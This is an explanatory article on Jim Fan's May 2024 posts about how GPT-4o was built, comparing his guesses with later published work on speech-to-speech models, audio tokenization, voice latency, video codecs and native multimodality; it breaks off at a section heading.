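# Jim Fan's analysis of GPT-4o and natively multimodal models

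## What Jim Fan wrote about GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni" because the model accepts text, sound, images and video, and can produce text, sound and images. In the launch demonstration, people talked with it aloud, interrupted it and pointed a phone camera at things for it to comment on. The same day, Jim Fan, an AI researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, posted on X about how he thought OpenAI had built the model and where it would lead. He had written a shorter post the day before about how long voice assistants take to reply, and he added one about Google on 14 May. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built the model, so much of what Fan wrote was educated guesswork.

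In May 2024, Fan was a senior research manager at NVIDIA and its lead for embodied AI, according to Goldman (2024) in *Google I/O shows why the search giant is sitting pretty against OpenAI*. Embodied AI deals with robots and other agents that act in a world. By late 2026, his X profile, reproduced in SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Jim Fan's profile on X*, gave his title as Director of Robotics and Distinguished Scientist. His best-known agent is Voyager (2023), which uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft and stores each skill it learns as code. He had been OpenAI's first intern in 2016, but he wrote about GPT-4o as an outsider.

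Fan often posted analyses of new models on the day they launched. In February 2024, he called Sora, OpenAI's video generator, a "data-driven physics engine" in a post that received 6.2 million views, according to SuperX. That September, he posted a similar analysis of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

### Three models in a row

ChatGPT could already talk before GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), describes the older Voice Mode as a pipeline of three separate models. A simple automatic speech recognition (ASR) model transcribed the user's speech. A large language model (LLM), either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then read the transcript and wrote a reply, which a simple text-to-speech (TTS) model turned into sound.

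The chain was slow and lost information. Latency, the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply, averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Each stage had to wait for the one before it. GPT-4 received only a transcript, so it had no access to the speaker's tone, background noise or whether several people were talking. It also could not laugh or sing, because it could only write text. AI Engineer's summary of a 2024 conference talk by OpenAI's Romain Huet describes the same two problems with the hand-offs between models, and OpenAI was still citing them in 2026 when it explained the design of a later voice system.

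GPT-4o replaced the chain with one network. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are discrete units from a fixed vocabulary. With GPT-4o's vocabulary, a two-sentence greeting that OpenAI printed in twenty languages takes 24 tokens in English and 33 in Gujarati, which took 145 with the previous vocabulary. A token can also stand for a snippet of sound or a piece of an image, so one network can handle both speech and text. As Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her* put it that week, "all information is just tokens", and a model can take them in mixed together.

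OpenAI trained this network end-to-end, meaning it trained the whole path from input to output at once. In a pipeline, engineers train the transcriber and the synthesizer separately, each on its own task, and don't adjust either one based on how well the whole conversation goes. End-to-end training uses errors in the final output to adjust every part of the network that contributed to them.

With GPT-4o the average delay fell to 320 milliseconds, about a seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4. The shortest delay was 232 milliseconds. OpenAI says these delays are similar to the time people take to answer each other.

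The two older versions differed only in the middle model, so moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 2.6 seconds. Transcription and synthesis together cannot have taken more than 2.8 seconds, the total delay with GPT-3.5. Removing those two steps alone would not have cut the delay from 5.4 seconds to a third of a second. The middle step must also have become shorter, either because the new model ran faster or because it could start speaking before it had composed the whole reply.

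### What people could try that day

Very little of this reached users on 13 May. OpenAI released text and image input with text output to ChatGPT users, including those on the free tier, and to developers, who paid half the price of its previous model, GPT-4 Turbo. The spoken conversation, live video and the model's own image generation had only been demonstrated. OpenAI promised paying subscribers an early version of the new Voice Mode "in the coming weeks" and planned to give a small group of partners access to audio and video. It said the delay was due to the new risks of audio and unfinished work on infrastructure and safety.

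The gap confused people. Two days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison noted that many users were discovering the voice button in the ChatGPT app for the first time and mistaking the old voice mode it opened for the new feature. Anyone outside OpenAI and its testers who described the new voice that week was describing a demonstration, and as far as Fan's post shows, he was too.

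### The post on the eve of the launch

Before the event the press expected some kind of voice assistant, and Fan posted about the obstacle that such a product would face. Coinlive carries the post in a translated report by the Chinese outlet Huxiu. The English has therefore gone through Chinese and back, and it is not Fan's wording to the letter, but the content is clear. Almost all voice AI, he wrote, goes through three stages:

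1. Speech recognition turns audio into a first text. His example was Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model.
2. A language model plans what to say next and turns the first text into a second.
3. Speech synthesis turns the second text into audio, as ElevenLabs (a commercial voice generator) and VALL-E (a Microsoft research model) do.

He concluded that going through all three causes huge delays. Just before this, the report includes an unattributed remark that waiting five seconds for each response would ruin the experience, no matter how real the synthetic voice sounded. It reads like part of the same post.

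The Digital Speaker's *Talking the Talk*, an article published before the launch, pointed to a post by Fan as a sketch of how the expected assistant could work. The article anticipated a system that would combine GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images), Whisper and Voice Engine (OpenAI's speech synthesizer), and that would handle interruptions and multiple speakers. Such a system would still have been a pipeline, though a better integrated one. In its announcement, OpenAI then described the design it was replacing, which had the same three steps that Fan had listed.

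### The long post of 13 May

Fan posted his main analysis on X at 18:40 UTC, late morning in California, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID. He began by making fun of the excitement, writing that readers' timelines were full of "insane" and "HER". He asked readers to calm down and "think step by step", a common phrase in chatbot prompts.

The text survives in a copy that a reader saved with a link to the original, and a newsletter from the same week quotes the passages on the assistant's personality and on Apple in the same words. The reader's copy also has footnotes and a closing list of "tricks", on topics such as the larger vocabulary and the new desktop app. These appear to be the reader's own additions. At least one item on the list conflicts with Fan's account, attributing the handling of interruptions to a separate voice activity detector, whereas Fan thought the model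 itself had learned it. A footnote to the words about streaming video links to a correction that another X user, Reza Sayar, posted about four hours after Fan's post.

Fan mixed observations that anyone could make from the demonstration, inferences about engineering that OpenAI had not disclosed, and predictions about the market. These need different kinds of evidence, so they are better considered separately.

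### What Fan saw in the demonstration

His first technical statement was that OpenAI had found a way to "map audio to audio directly". This followed from OpenAI's announcement that a single network handled all inputs and outputs. In the same sentence, he wrote that OpenAI could stream video in real time to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The Japan Times (2024) called the model's ability to discuss what the phone camera showed the most impressive thing about it, but the demonstration did not show whether the model received continuous video or a series of still pictures, so Fan's statement about video was an interpretation.

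Fan also found the assistant "much more lively and even a bit flirty", and wrote that it was trying, perhaps too hard, to sound like *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson. He added that OpenAI had seemed to suppress this sort of personality in the past. The Japan Times also described a coy female voice complimenting a young man on his OpenAI hoodie, and reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted the word "Her" during the demonstration.

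### What he inferred about the engineering

Fan thought building the system took some new research on architecture and on how to turn sound and video into tokens, but was mostly a problem of data and system optimization, "as most things are".

A speech-to-speech model must learn from conversations, with their pauses and overlaps, but most recorded speech is not neatly labeled. One of the two possible sources Fan named was natural dialogue from YouTube, podcasts, television series and films. Engineers could label these recordings automatically by training Whisper to mark where the speaker changes or to separate overlapping voices.

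The other source was synthetic, and it gave the old pipeline a new job. OpenAI could run the slow three-stage pipeline offline, with the most powerful models available, where nobody would mind the delay:

speech 1 → text 1 → text 2 → speech 2

The language model in the middle could decide when to stop talking and simulate how to resume after an interruption. It could also write out "thought traces", reasoning that never reaches the loudspeaker but improves the reply. GPT-4o would then learn to go from speech 1 straight to speech 2. This is distillation, training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or system. Fan mentioned optional auxiliary loss functions based on the intermediate data. A loss function measures how wrong a model's output is, and training reduces it. Fan gave no formula, but a standard way to write his idea would be

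total loss = loss(speech 2) + *a* · loss(text 1) + *b* · loss(text 2)

where *a* and *b* set how much the model's grasp of the transcript and of the written reply counts during training. Afterwards the model would answer in speech without producing any text on the way.

It is hard to tell whether Fan was suggesting how to get good data or reporting what OpenAI had done. He wrote that good data "can come from" the two sources, which reads as a suggestion. A few lines later, he wrote in the present tense that GPT-4o distills from speech to speech, as if reporting OpenAI's method. OpenAI did not state in its announcement where the conversational data came from, so it is safer to read Fan's account as a suggestion.

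Fan was more careful about video, writing that OpenAI had "likely" developed its own neural codec, a network that compresses video straight into tokens for motion without rebuilding the full picture. An ordinary codec, the software that compresses video, saves space largely by storing what changes from frame to frame. The receiving computer rebuilds each frame as a full grid of red, green and blue values, which a model would then have to convert into tokens. Fan argued that doing this for every frame would take too long for live conversation. He also described a small, energy-efficient network on the phone that would send more tokens when the scene was interesting and fewer when it was not, but only as an example of what "could be". His whole argument depends on the model needing every frame, which the demonstration did not establish.

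Fan also wrote that he had not expected GPT-4o to come so close to GPT-5, which he connected with a rumored model called "Arrakis" that would take in and produce several kinds of data. He thought GPT-4o was probably an early checkpoint of GPT-5, meaning a copy saved before training had finished. He inferred from the name that OpenAI would rather exceed expectations for a GPT-4.5 than fall short of those for a GPT-5, and that, with Google's developer conference due the next day, a modest name would give the company more time. He called this both a sign of insecurity and a smart move. These claims are the most speculative part of the post, because the only public evidence for the rumor or the motive was the model's name and the timing of the announcement.

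### What he expected to follow

Fan's forecasts were commercial. He wrote that OpenAI was "eating Character AI's lunch". Character AI's users chat with invented personalities, and Fan thought the two companies' products overlapped almost completely and that OpenAI had far greater distribution. He called the launch a pivot towards emotional AI.

His biggest prediction was about the iPhone: "Whoever wins Apple first wins big time." He described three levels of integration with iOS, the iPhone's operating system. At the first, Apple would replace its assistant Siri with a smaller GPT-4o, which OpenAI would distill to run entirely on the phone. Users could pay to upgrade to the cloud version. At the second, the camera or screen would feed directly into the model, and the chip would have built-in support for neural codecs. At the third, the model could operate the phone's own functions and devices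 in the home. Fan thought this could become an AI agent with a billion users from the start, and he compared it to Tesla's driving software, which improves with the data its customers' cars collect.

### The post of 14 May on Google

Google held its developer conference the next day and announced AI features across its products. Fan wrote on X that "Google's strongest moat is distribution" and that Gemini, Google's family of models, could become the most used in the world without being the best. Goldman quoted the post in *Fortune* on 15 May to support her argument that Google could put its models into Search, Gmail, Maps and Android, which already had billions of users.

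As in his post betting on Apple, Fan gave more weight to the number of people a company already reached than to a lead in model quality. By that reasoning, OpenAI needed a partner because it had no phone or operating system of its own. Goldman made the same connection, writing that a rumored deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones could give OpenAI the distribution it lacked.

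## Speech in, speech out: one network instead of three

Fan's first technical claim is that GPT-4o maps audio directly to audio. A single network that does this is called a speech-to-speech model. Commentators in May 2024 tended to conflate this property with low latency and with full-duplex conversation, in which a system can listen and speak at the same time.

A system can have one of these without the others. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open voice model from the Paris lab Kyutai, reviews several earlier examples. Spectron was a single network, but it wrote out its whole reply as text before producing any sound, so it could not converse in real time. dGSLM, also a single network, handled both sides of a conversation at once but did not run live. Another team achieved some of the give-and-take of full-duplex conversation with a pipeline by keeping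 the speech recognizer running alongside the text generator.

Will Depue of OpenAI wrote that week that GPT-4o was a "natively multimodal token in, multimodal token out model", and that people were wrong to think of it as a text model with a voice attached. He wrote that users can make it talk faster just by asking. Interconnects likewise said that a request for a different voice or speed changes the audio that the model itself produces. Depue's description supports Fan's claim from inside the company, but only the part about a single network.

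Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Microsoft's Bing, described GPT-4o's voice capability as "two-way, streaming, interruptible, low-latency, full-duplex native speech". OpenAI's later accounts contradict the "full-duplex" part.

Robert Lukoszko, another commentator, considered only latency. He was "80% sure" that a small, fast model spoke the first four words within 200 milliseconds and GPT-4o then took over, because so many replies opened with "Sure" or "Of course". He withdrew the guess after seeing GPT-4o sing on request in a demonstration. The guess was wrong about GPT-4o, but developers later used much the same technique elsewhere.

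### How speech becomes tokens

OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's audio tokens, but Kyutai has published Moshi's, which show one way to convert between sound and tokens. Moshi uses Mimi, a neural audio codec.

1. Sound enters Mimi as 24,000 samples a second. Successive layers shorten the sequence by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2. Multiplied together, these make 1,920, which leaves 12.5 frames a second. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds and consists of 512 numbers.
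2. Mimi approximates each frame using eight codebooks, which are lists of reference vectors learned in training. It picks the best-fitting entry from each codebook and adds the eight together. The tokens are the positions of those entries in their lists.
3. To play the sound back, a decoder turns the sum into 80 milliseconds of audio.

Each codebook has 2,048 entries, or 2 to the power of 11, so a token takes 11 bits:

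12.5 frames per second × 8 tokens per frame × 11 bits per token = 1,100 bits per second

The same sound, stored uncompressed at 16 bits per sample, would take 384,000 bits a second, about 350 times as much.

One of the eight tokens carries most of the linguistic content. Kyutai trained that token's codebook to imitate WavLM, a speech model whose internal representations track what a speaker is saying. The other seven tokens carry acoustic detail such as the character of the voice and the sound of the room. Their codebooks work in a chain, each encoding the error left by the previous one. WavLM uses audio from later in a recording, which a live system cannot do, but Mimi needs WavLM only during training.

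Even after this compression, speech makes long sequences. Moshi uses 100 tokens for each second of audio, while a transcript of the same English speech would take three or four. Five minutes of audio would take 30,000 steps if one large network had to produce every token one at a time. Moshi therefore runs its large network, which has about 7 billion parameters, once per frame and uses a much smaller network to produce the individual tokens.

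OpenAI's prices hint at how many tokens GPT-4o uses for audio. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024), audio input cost $100 per million tokens, or about 6 cents a minute, and audio output cost $200 per million, or about 24 cents a minute. That is roughly 10 tokens a second for input and 20 for output, far below Moshi's 100. Either GPT-4o fits much more audio into each token, or OpenAI bills several tokens as one.

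### Fan's recipe and the published ones

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training recipe in enough detail to check Fan's guess. Other labs' published recipes make it possible to test the ingredients he proposed: recorded dialogue, synthetic dialogue, unspoken "thought traces" and distillation into a model that produces no intermediate text.

Kyutai used recorded speech much as Fan suggested. It collected 7 million hours of audio, transcribed it with Whisper and used PyAnnote to mark who was speaking when. It then used these labels to put one speaker on one audio stream and everyone else on another. But Défossez and colleagues found the result "far from being sufficient" for natural conversation. The separated streams contained no overlapping speech, and a speaker's stream was perfectly silent whenever they weren't talking. In real conversation, people overlap for 10 to 20% of their speaking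 time. To teach overlap, Kyutai used 2,000 hours of telephone calls from an older research collection, in which each caller was recorded on a separate channel. Podcasts and films, which Fan proposed, are rarely available in that form.

Synthetic dialogue also mattered. Kyutai had a language model write conversations between a user and Moshi, with instructions to use short turns and plenty of small acknowledgments, and then synthesized more than 20,000 hours of speech from the scripts. One actor provided Moshi's voice in over 70 speaking styles, while the user's voice changed from one example to the next. In some scripts, the user asked about the Eiffel Tower in Beijing so that Moshi would learn to correct false premises. This process matches only the second half of Fan's pipeline, because both sides of the conversation started as text and there was no spoken question to transcribe. A later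 paper, *Scaling Speech-Text Pretraining with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, describes a model trained on a trillion tokens, 600 billion of them synthetic mixtures of speech and text. It reached 31% accuracy on spoken questions, compared with Moshi's 13%.

The published systems differ most from Fan's account in their use of intermediate text, which he expected to disappear after training. Moshi keeps a stream of text tokens, which Kyutai calls the Inner Monologue, alongside its audio. At each step the model first predicts a piece of the word it is about to say, or a filler token if there is none, and then the matching audio. Kyutai found this to be one of the most important choices for speech quality, but it ties the model to languages that its text vocabulary covers. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapted Moshi to Hindi, could keep the Mimi codec unchanged but had to replace the whole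 text vocabulary.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes another arrangement, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Thinker takes in text, sound and images and generates the reply as text, which the Talker turns into speech tokens. The Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations, which let it set a suitable tone before the sentence is complete. It still needs the text, because words that sound different can have very similar representations. The team trained the two parts together, so a model can generate text on the way to speech and still count as end-to-end. Its audio encoder started as a copy of Whisper's.

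*Internalizing ASR with Implicit Chain of Thought for Efficient Speech-to-Speech Conversational LLM* (2024) is the closest published match to Fan's distillation idea. A speech model fine-tuned on a medium-sized set of audio alone produced incomprehensible conversation. Adding transcripts as intermediate steps fixed much of this but slowed the replies. The researchers then trained the model to skip the transcript of the user's speech (Fan's "text 1") but still write its own reply as text ("text 2") before speaking.

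Other researchers went the opposite way and kept more of the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued that existing end-to-end systems need a lot of data and often give incoherent answers. They instead trained the model on conversation as a sequence of steps similar to speech recognition and other tasks it had already learned.

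None of this text is the unspoken reasoning Fan had in mind. Moshi's Inner Monologue holds only the words Moshi says aloud. Adding such reasoning to speech models was still a research topic in September 2026, when *RetroThinker* (2026) proposed a way to do it.

So Fan was right about the kinds of data that work, but probably too optimistic about doing without text. We don't know whether OpenAI followed any of this with GPT-4o, and its later documents are no more specific. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for a successor, lists public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

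### From Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live

OpenAI's developer guide *Introduction to gpt-4o* (2024) paired the model with Whisper until GPT-4o's speech became available. Subscribers got the new voice, called Advanced Voice Mode, over the following summer and autumn. Willison had it play a Californian pelican that spoke Spanish with a Russian accent, though he noted it might refuse to sing. On 1 October 2024, OpenAI opened the Realtime API, which gave developers the same version of GPT-4o.

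After that, OpenAI's voice models diverged from its main models. When OpenAI released gpt-realtime in August 2025, Willison expected it to be related to GPT-5 but found that its training data ended in October 2023, as GPT-4o's did. Peter Bakkum of OpenAI told him that the model's mix of data was so particular that it was "not really 4o or 5". In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 to developers, with what it called "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". ChatGPT's voice mode stayed on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o launched. Willison had mostly stopped using it by then because the model was so old and weak.

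All these models worked in turns. A small separate model, the turn detector, detected when the user had finished, and only then could the main model start replying. Uberti and Malkani of OpenAI (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that detecting the end of a turn too early cuts the user off, while detecting it too late makes the assistant feel slow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the detection relied on silence, so a short pause or background noise could make the assistant interrupt.

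The reader whose notes on Fan's post credited a voice activity detector with deciding when to speak was therefore right. OpenAI had merged the recognition, language and synthesis models into one, but kept the detector as a separate, fourth model. Parakhin's "full-duplex" could describe the audio connection, which carried sound both ways, but not the merged model.

Moshi is a full-duplex model, so at every 80-millisecond step it receives the user's latest audio tokens and produces its own, even if they only encode silence. It has no separate signal for the end of a turn. Its theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds, one frame to take in sound and one more before the acoustic tokens come out. In practice it takes about 200 milliseconds, while people average around 230.

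Thinking Machines, a company founded by Mira Murati, who had presented GPT-4o at its launch, took a similar approach on a larger scale. Its model, announced in May 2026 in *Interaction Models*, alternates between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output. Sean Goedecke points out that such a model switches between listening and speaking too quickly for the user to notice, rather than doing both at once. In the company's own tests, it began responding after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at its lowest reasoning setting. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), a news analysis, notes that the company has not disclosed its training data or methods.

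On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's old voice mode with GPT-Live, which removes the turn detector from the audio path. Many times a second, the voice model decides whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user talks. In early tests by Speak, a language-learning company, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems had, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

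A model that controls its own timing can also get it wrong. Kyutai listed replying too quickly, staying silent and missing the point among Moshi's remaining faults. During the GPT-Live preview, the model kept interrupting Willison to laugh at things he had not meant as jokes, including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He reported the interruptions, and OpenAI seems to have made them rarer.

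ChatGPT still displays a conversation as separate messages, and some of OpenAI's safety and analytics systems are designed for that format. A server therefore reconstructs the turns afterward from partial transcripts and timing, without delaying the audio.

### The connection between phone and model

Fan also wrote that, for video, the communication protocol and the network's inference "must be co-optimized". OpenAI's engineers came to the same view about speech.

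OpenAI's voice system uses WebRTC, an open standard for live audio and video that browsers and phones already support. Zhang and McDonald (2026), in *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale*, explain that its main advantage for AI is that audio arrives as a continuous stream, so processing can start before the user has finished speaking. Lightweight relays around the world receive data from nearby users and forward it to the server that holds each session. OpenAI encodes a routing hint in an identifier that WebRTC already sends, so the relay can find that server without a separate lookup.

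For GPT-Live, OpenAI also shortened the connection setup. An ordinary WebRTC session takes six round trips between phone and server to start, because older protocols in the stack repeat each other's work. OpenAI's version, WARP, needs one. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the conversation can start half a second sooner. Another addition, Instant Connect, settles the session's parameters in advance.

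Uberti and Malkani describe matching changes on the model's side. A full-duplex model has to process sound continuously, so OpenAI began measuring a processor's capacity by how many conversations it could sustain with every frame on time, rather than how many requests it could handle. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's memory, a second copy of the model loads a condensed version of the conversation in the background and takes over without a pause.

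This is the joint design Fan called for, though more conservative than he imagined. He expected a neural codec to send tokens from the device. OpenAI instead kept standard WebRTC on the phone and made its improvements backward-compatible. Its servers convert the audio for the model.

### How much of GPT-Live is end-to-end

GPT-Live handles conversation in one model but passes difficult questions to another. At launch, the second model was GPT-5.5, which could search or reason in the background while the voice model kept talking. According to OpenAI's system card, the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

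Developers can choose the background model, including one from another company. The whole system therefore cannot have been trained end to end, because training on errors in the spoken reply could not have adjusted a model that someone plugs in later. The term "end-to-end" fits the voice model, but for hard questions the assistant as a whole is closer to a pipeline again, with a text model in the middle that has no direct access to the speaker's tone.

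The split also reverses part of Fan's recipe, which used the most powerful models only as teachers. A distilled model's knowledge dates from when its teachers trained it, and ChatGPT's aging voice mode showed how quickly a voice model can fall behind. Delegation lets OpenAI upgrade the reasoning model without retraining the voice model. Thinking Machines made the same choice. On a test of reasoning over spoken questions, its voice model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with a background model.

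Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, had already argued for keeping the reasoning in text. In *What I’ve Learned Building Voice Applications*, he recommends speech-to-speech models for quick prototypes and low-stakes conversations, but prefers a pipeline where he needs control. He found that voice models seemed to reason less well, perhaps because spoken answers have to be short. Text also lets a developer check a reply before the user gets it. In his example, if a customer-service agent's reply promises a refund, the software should first confirm that company policy allows the refund and then actually issue it.

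His pipeline initially took 5 to 9 seconds to answer. To hide the wait, his team had the system say a quick, noncommittal phrase such as "Hmm, let me think about that" while slower models generated the full reply. With other improvements, this cut the delay to 0.5 to 1 second. Lukoszko had imagined essentially the same technique inside GPT-4o, and GPT-Live also keeps the conversation going while it waits for the background model.

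Delegation addresses Ng's complaint about reasoning better than the one about control. OpenAI monitors GPT-Live's output as the model speaks and can redirect it, interrupt it or end the call, but by then the user may have heard part of the sentence. In Ng's refund case, the background model can check the policy before any refund is issued, but the voice model might say "Sure, I'm happy to issue a refund" while the check is running.

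## Video streams, images and what "natively multimodal" means

Fan's boldest guess about the engineering was that GPT-4o received video through a neural codec, which encoded the changes between frames as tokens. He thought a small neural network on the phone might control how many tokens were sent.

### Key frames and motion

Ordinary video compression already separates a picture from its changes. As Deb Sarkar, Pautrat and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE-VideoLM*, explain, a codec stores an occasional frame as a complete image, called an I-frame or key frame. Streaming services typically use one every 5 to 10 seconds. Most of the frames in between can be P-frames, which contain only two things:

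- Motion vectors record how far each block of pixels has moved since the previous frame. A block usually measures up to 16 by 16 pixels.
- Residuals correct whatever the movement doesn't explain, such as a change in the light.

The player rebuilds each P-frame from the frame before it:

new frame = previous frame with its blocks moved + residuals

If a ball rolls across a table, the file needs the table once and then little more than the ball's movement.

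Most video models don't take advantage of this compression. The software rebuilds every selected frame as a full picture, and an image encoder turns each picture into the same number of tokens, even if nothing has changed. Most of the computation happens when the encoder processes the picture and the language model processes the resulting tokens. Fan blamed the delay on decompressing each frame, but phones do that 30 times a second when playing a clip.

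### What OpenAI's own guide did

In its developer guide of 13 May 2024, OpenAI told programmers that they could not send video to GPT-4o directly and had to send selected frames as still images. The sample code took one frame every two seconds by default, but the worked example took one per second and extracted 218 frames from a recap of an OpenAI event.

The frames had to be sparse because each one uses tokens, and GPT-4o can consider at most 128,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, the model uses 85 tokens for an image in low detail, the setting in the guide.

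| Frames sent | Tokens per minute | Time to fill the context window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per second | 153,000 | 50 seconds |
| 1 per second | 5,100 | 25 minutes |
| 1 every two seconds | 2,550 | 50 minutes |

These figures leave no room for the conversation and assume that a picture shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels is detailed enough. In high detail, GPT-4o uses 85 tokens plus 170 for each 512-pixel square after resizing. A 1920 by 1080 frame therefore takes 1,105 tokens, and even one frame per second would fill the window in under two minutes.

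Durner, in *GPT-4o multimodality cookbook*, took the sample code as proof that GPT-4o did not yet process video natively. The code does show this for the service available to developers. But the launch demonstration ran on software that OpenAI had not released, so the guide can't rule out that the demonstration used a special codec.

### Live video in ChatGPT

OpenAI released live video and screen sharing to paying ChatGPT users on 12 December 2024, seven months after the demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finally launches screen and live video observation for paying ChatGPT users* (2024) notes that Google had launched similar features a day earlier. Willison (2024) introduced ChatGPT to his chickens by name, and it could identify each of them later in the conversation.

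The journalist Timothy Lee tested the feature in Understanding AI's *ChatGPT gets confused easily in Advanced Voice Mode*. He showed ChatGPT three coins and said he was adding one, but added two. ChatGPT counted four instead of five. He then said he was adding one more, but added three, and it counted five instead of eight. In another session, it kept reporting six quarters after he had removed them all. Lee's explanation was that the model receives the user's words and the camera's images as tokens in one sequence, and gives more weight to the words when the two conflict.

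Two of Lee's other tests bear more directly on Fan's guess. Lee asked ChatGPT to stop him when he held up a toy shark, and it stayed silent when the shark appeared. Afterwards it listed all the animals in the right order, including the shark, so it had been receiving images while nobody was speaking, but the app only let it respond when spoken to. Lee then asked for directions to a room at the end of an upstairs hallway and walked down the stairs instead. ChatGPT told him he was "doing great". A model that received motion data should have had a good chance of noticing the descent. Receiving only occasional still images would explain both results, although poor training could also explain the failure on the stairs.

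A reader of Lee's article noticed that Google's version seemed to take separate screenshots at regular intervals. Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* confirms this for Google's developer service, specifying a sequence of separate images, one per second, ideally at 768 by 768 pixels. One frame per second is also a common rate in research models, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

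When OpenAI added image input to its voice models, *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) explained that the system treats an image "more like adding a picture into the conversation" than like live video. The developer's app decides which pictures to send and when. Fan imagined a small network doing this job, but here ordinary software on the device does it and sends complete images. OpenAI's specification for the model lists video as "Not supported".

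GPT-Live launched in July 2026 without video or screen sharing. OpenAI kept both in the older voice modes and promised to add them to the new one.

The codec claim is therefore wrong for developers' use of GPT-4o. It is unconfirmed for ChatGPT's own camera feature because OpenAI has not disclosed how the app sends its pictures, but everything known about comparable services suggests that it sends still images.

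### Models that read the codec's data

Researchers have built working versions of the idea behind Fan's guess. *CoPE-VideoLM*, from Microsoft, Stanford and ETH Zurich, feeds a language model the motion vectors and residuals from an ordinary video file.

1. A standard image encoder turns each I-frame into a full set of tokens.
2. A small added network turns the changes in a P-frame into eight tokens, four for the motion vectors and four for the residuals. It has fewer than 15 million parameters, while the language model has 7 billion.
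3. The language model reads all these tokens in the order of the video.

The researchers first trained the small network to produce tokens that the language model could use alongside ordinary image tokens. They gave it the changes and the encoder's tokens for the previous frame, and trained it to predict the tokens the encoder would have produced for the new frame. This stage used two helper networks, which the researchers removed before training the complete model.

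In the tests, the researchers merged the changes from 30 frames into a single update, so eight seconds of video became one full picture and seven updates of eight tokens each. On a consumer graphics card, the model began its answer after 0.33 seconds, compared with 2.39 seconds for the original model it was based on, which read 64 full frames. On PerceptionTest, a set of questions about short videos, it scored 65.5% with about 7% of the tokens, while the original scored 67.9%. With four full pictures in every eight seconds, it scored 70.3% using a fifth of the tokens. It did slightly worse than the original on some other tests, such as NextQA, where it scored 82.1% against 83.2%.

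Applying this scheme to GPT-4o's prices gives a sense of how many tokens Fan's codec could have saved. Sending one 85-token picture every eight seconds, plus eight tokens for each of the other 239 frames, would use about 15,000 tokens a minute. That is a tenth of the tokens needed to send every frame in full, but about three times the number needed for one still per second.

Deb Sarkar and colleagues used the standard MPEG-4 codec, whereas Fan expected OpenAI to design a new one. Their system also merges a fixed number of frames no matter how much is happening in the video, which they list as a weakness. Fan's on-device network was meant to solve that problem.

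In *RESUME*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in *CoPE-VideoLM*, which encodes each set of changes without the picture it applies to. The same rightward movement can mean a rolling ball or a person stepping aside, depending on that picture. Their model starts a compact summary of the scene at each I-frame and updates it with every change. On three tests of reasoning about time, it beat the frame-based original by 2.8, 5.1 and 3.9 points, and *CoPE-VideoLM* by between 0.5 and 1.7 points.

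### What counts as natively multimodal

Fan called audio a "first-class modality" in GPT-4o, and Depue called the model "natively multimodal". A model is natively multimodal if its developers trained one network on several kinds of data from the start, instead of attaching parts to a finished text model. Training a model this way doesn't determine which kinds of data it can produce, or how many other models share its brand name.

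LLaVA-Video-7B, the model that both codec papers compared theirs with, is a text model with an image encoder attached. Its developers joined the encoder, SigLIP, to a language model, Qwen2-7B, and then trained the combination on videos. The result is not natively multimodal, even if the video training adjusted every part, because the language model had already learned language from text alone. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, puts GPT-4V in a similar category, as a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to accept images.

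A model with an encoder can still be natively multimodal, since a developer can train the encoder together with the rest of the model from the beginning. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o include people who worked on encoders, as Interconnects noted at the launch. The same article gives the best outside evidence that GPT-4o is natively multimodal. GPT-4o has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, twice that of GPT-4, and developers normally train a model from scratch when they change its vocabulary. OpenAI has not said when in training it added sound and images, so GPT-4o probably learned from them from the start, but this is unproven.

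A model may still be natively multimodal if it can take in images or audio but not generate them. Meta trained Chameleon to read and generate both text and images, but removed the weights for generating images before releasing it. The public version outputs only text, although its training was natively multimodal. Similarly, on GPT-4o's launch day, developers could send it images but get only text back. Stating a model's inputs and outputs separately is clearer than just calling it "multimodal."

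Brand names cause the most confusion because one name can cover several specialized, separately trained models. A product that accepts speech and returns pictures may pass the work between them. ChatGPT is such a product, as the history of its image generation shows.

### GPT-4o's pictures

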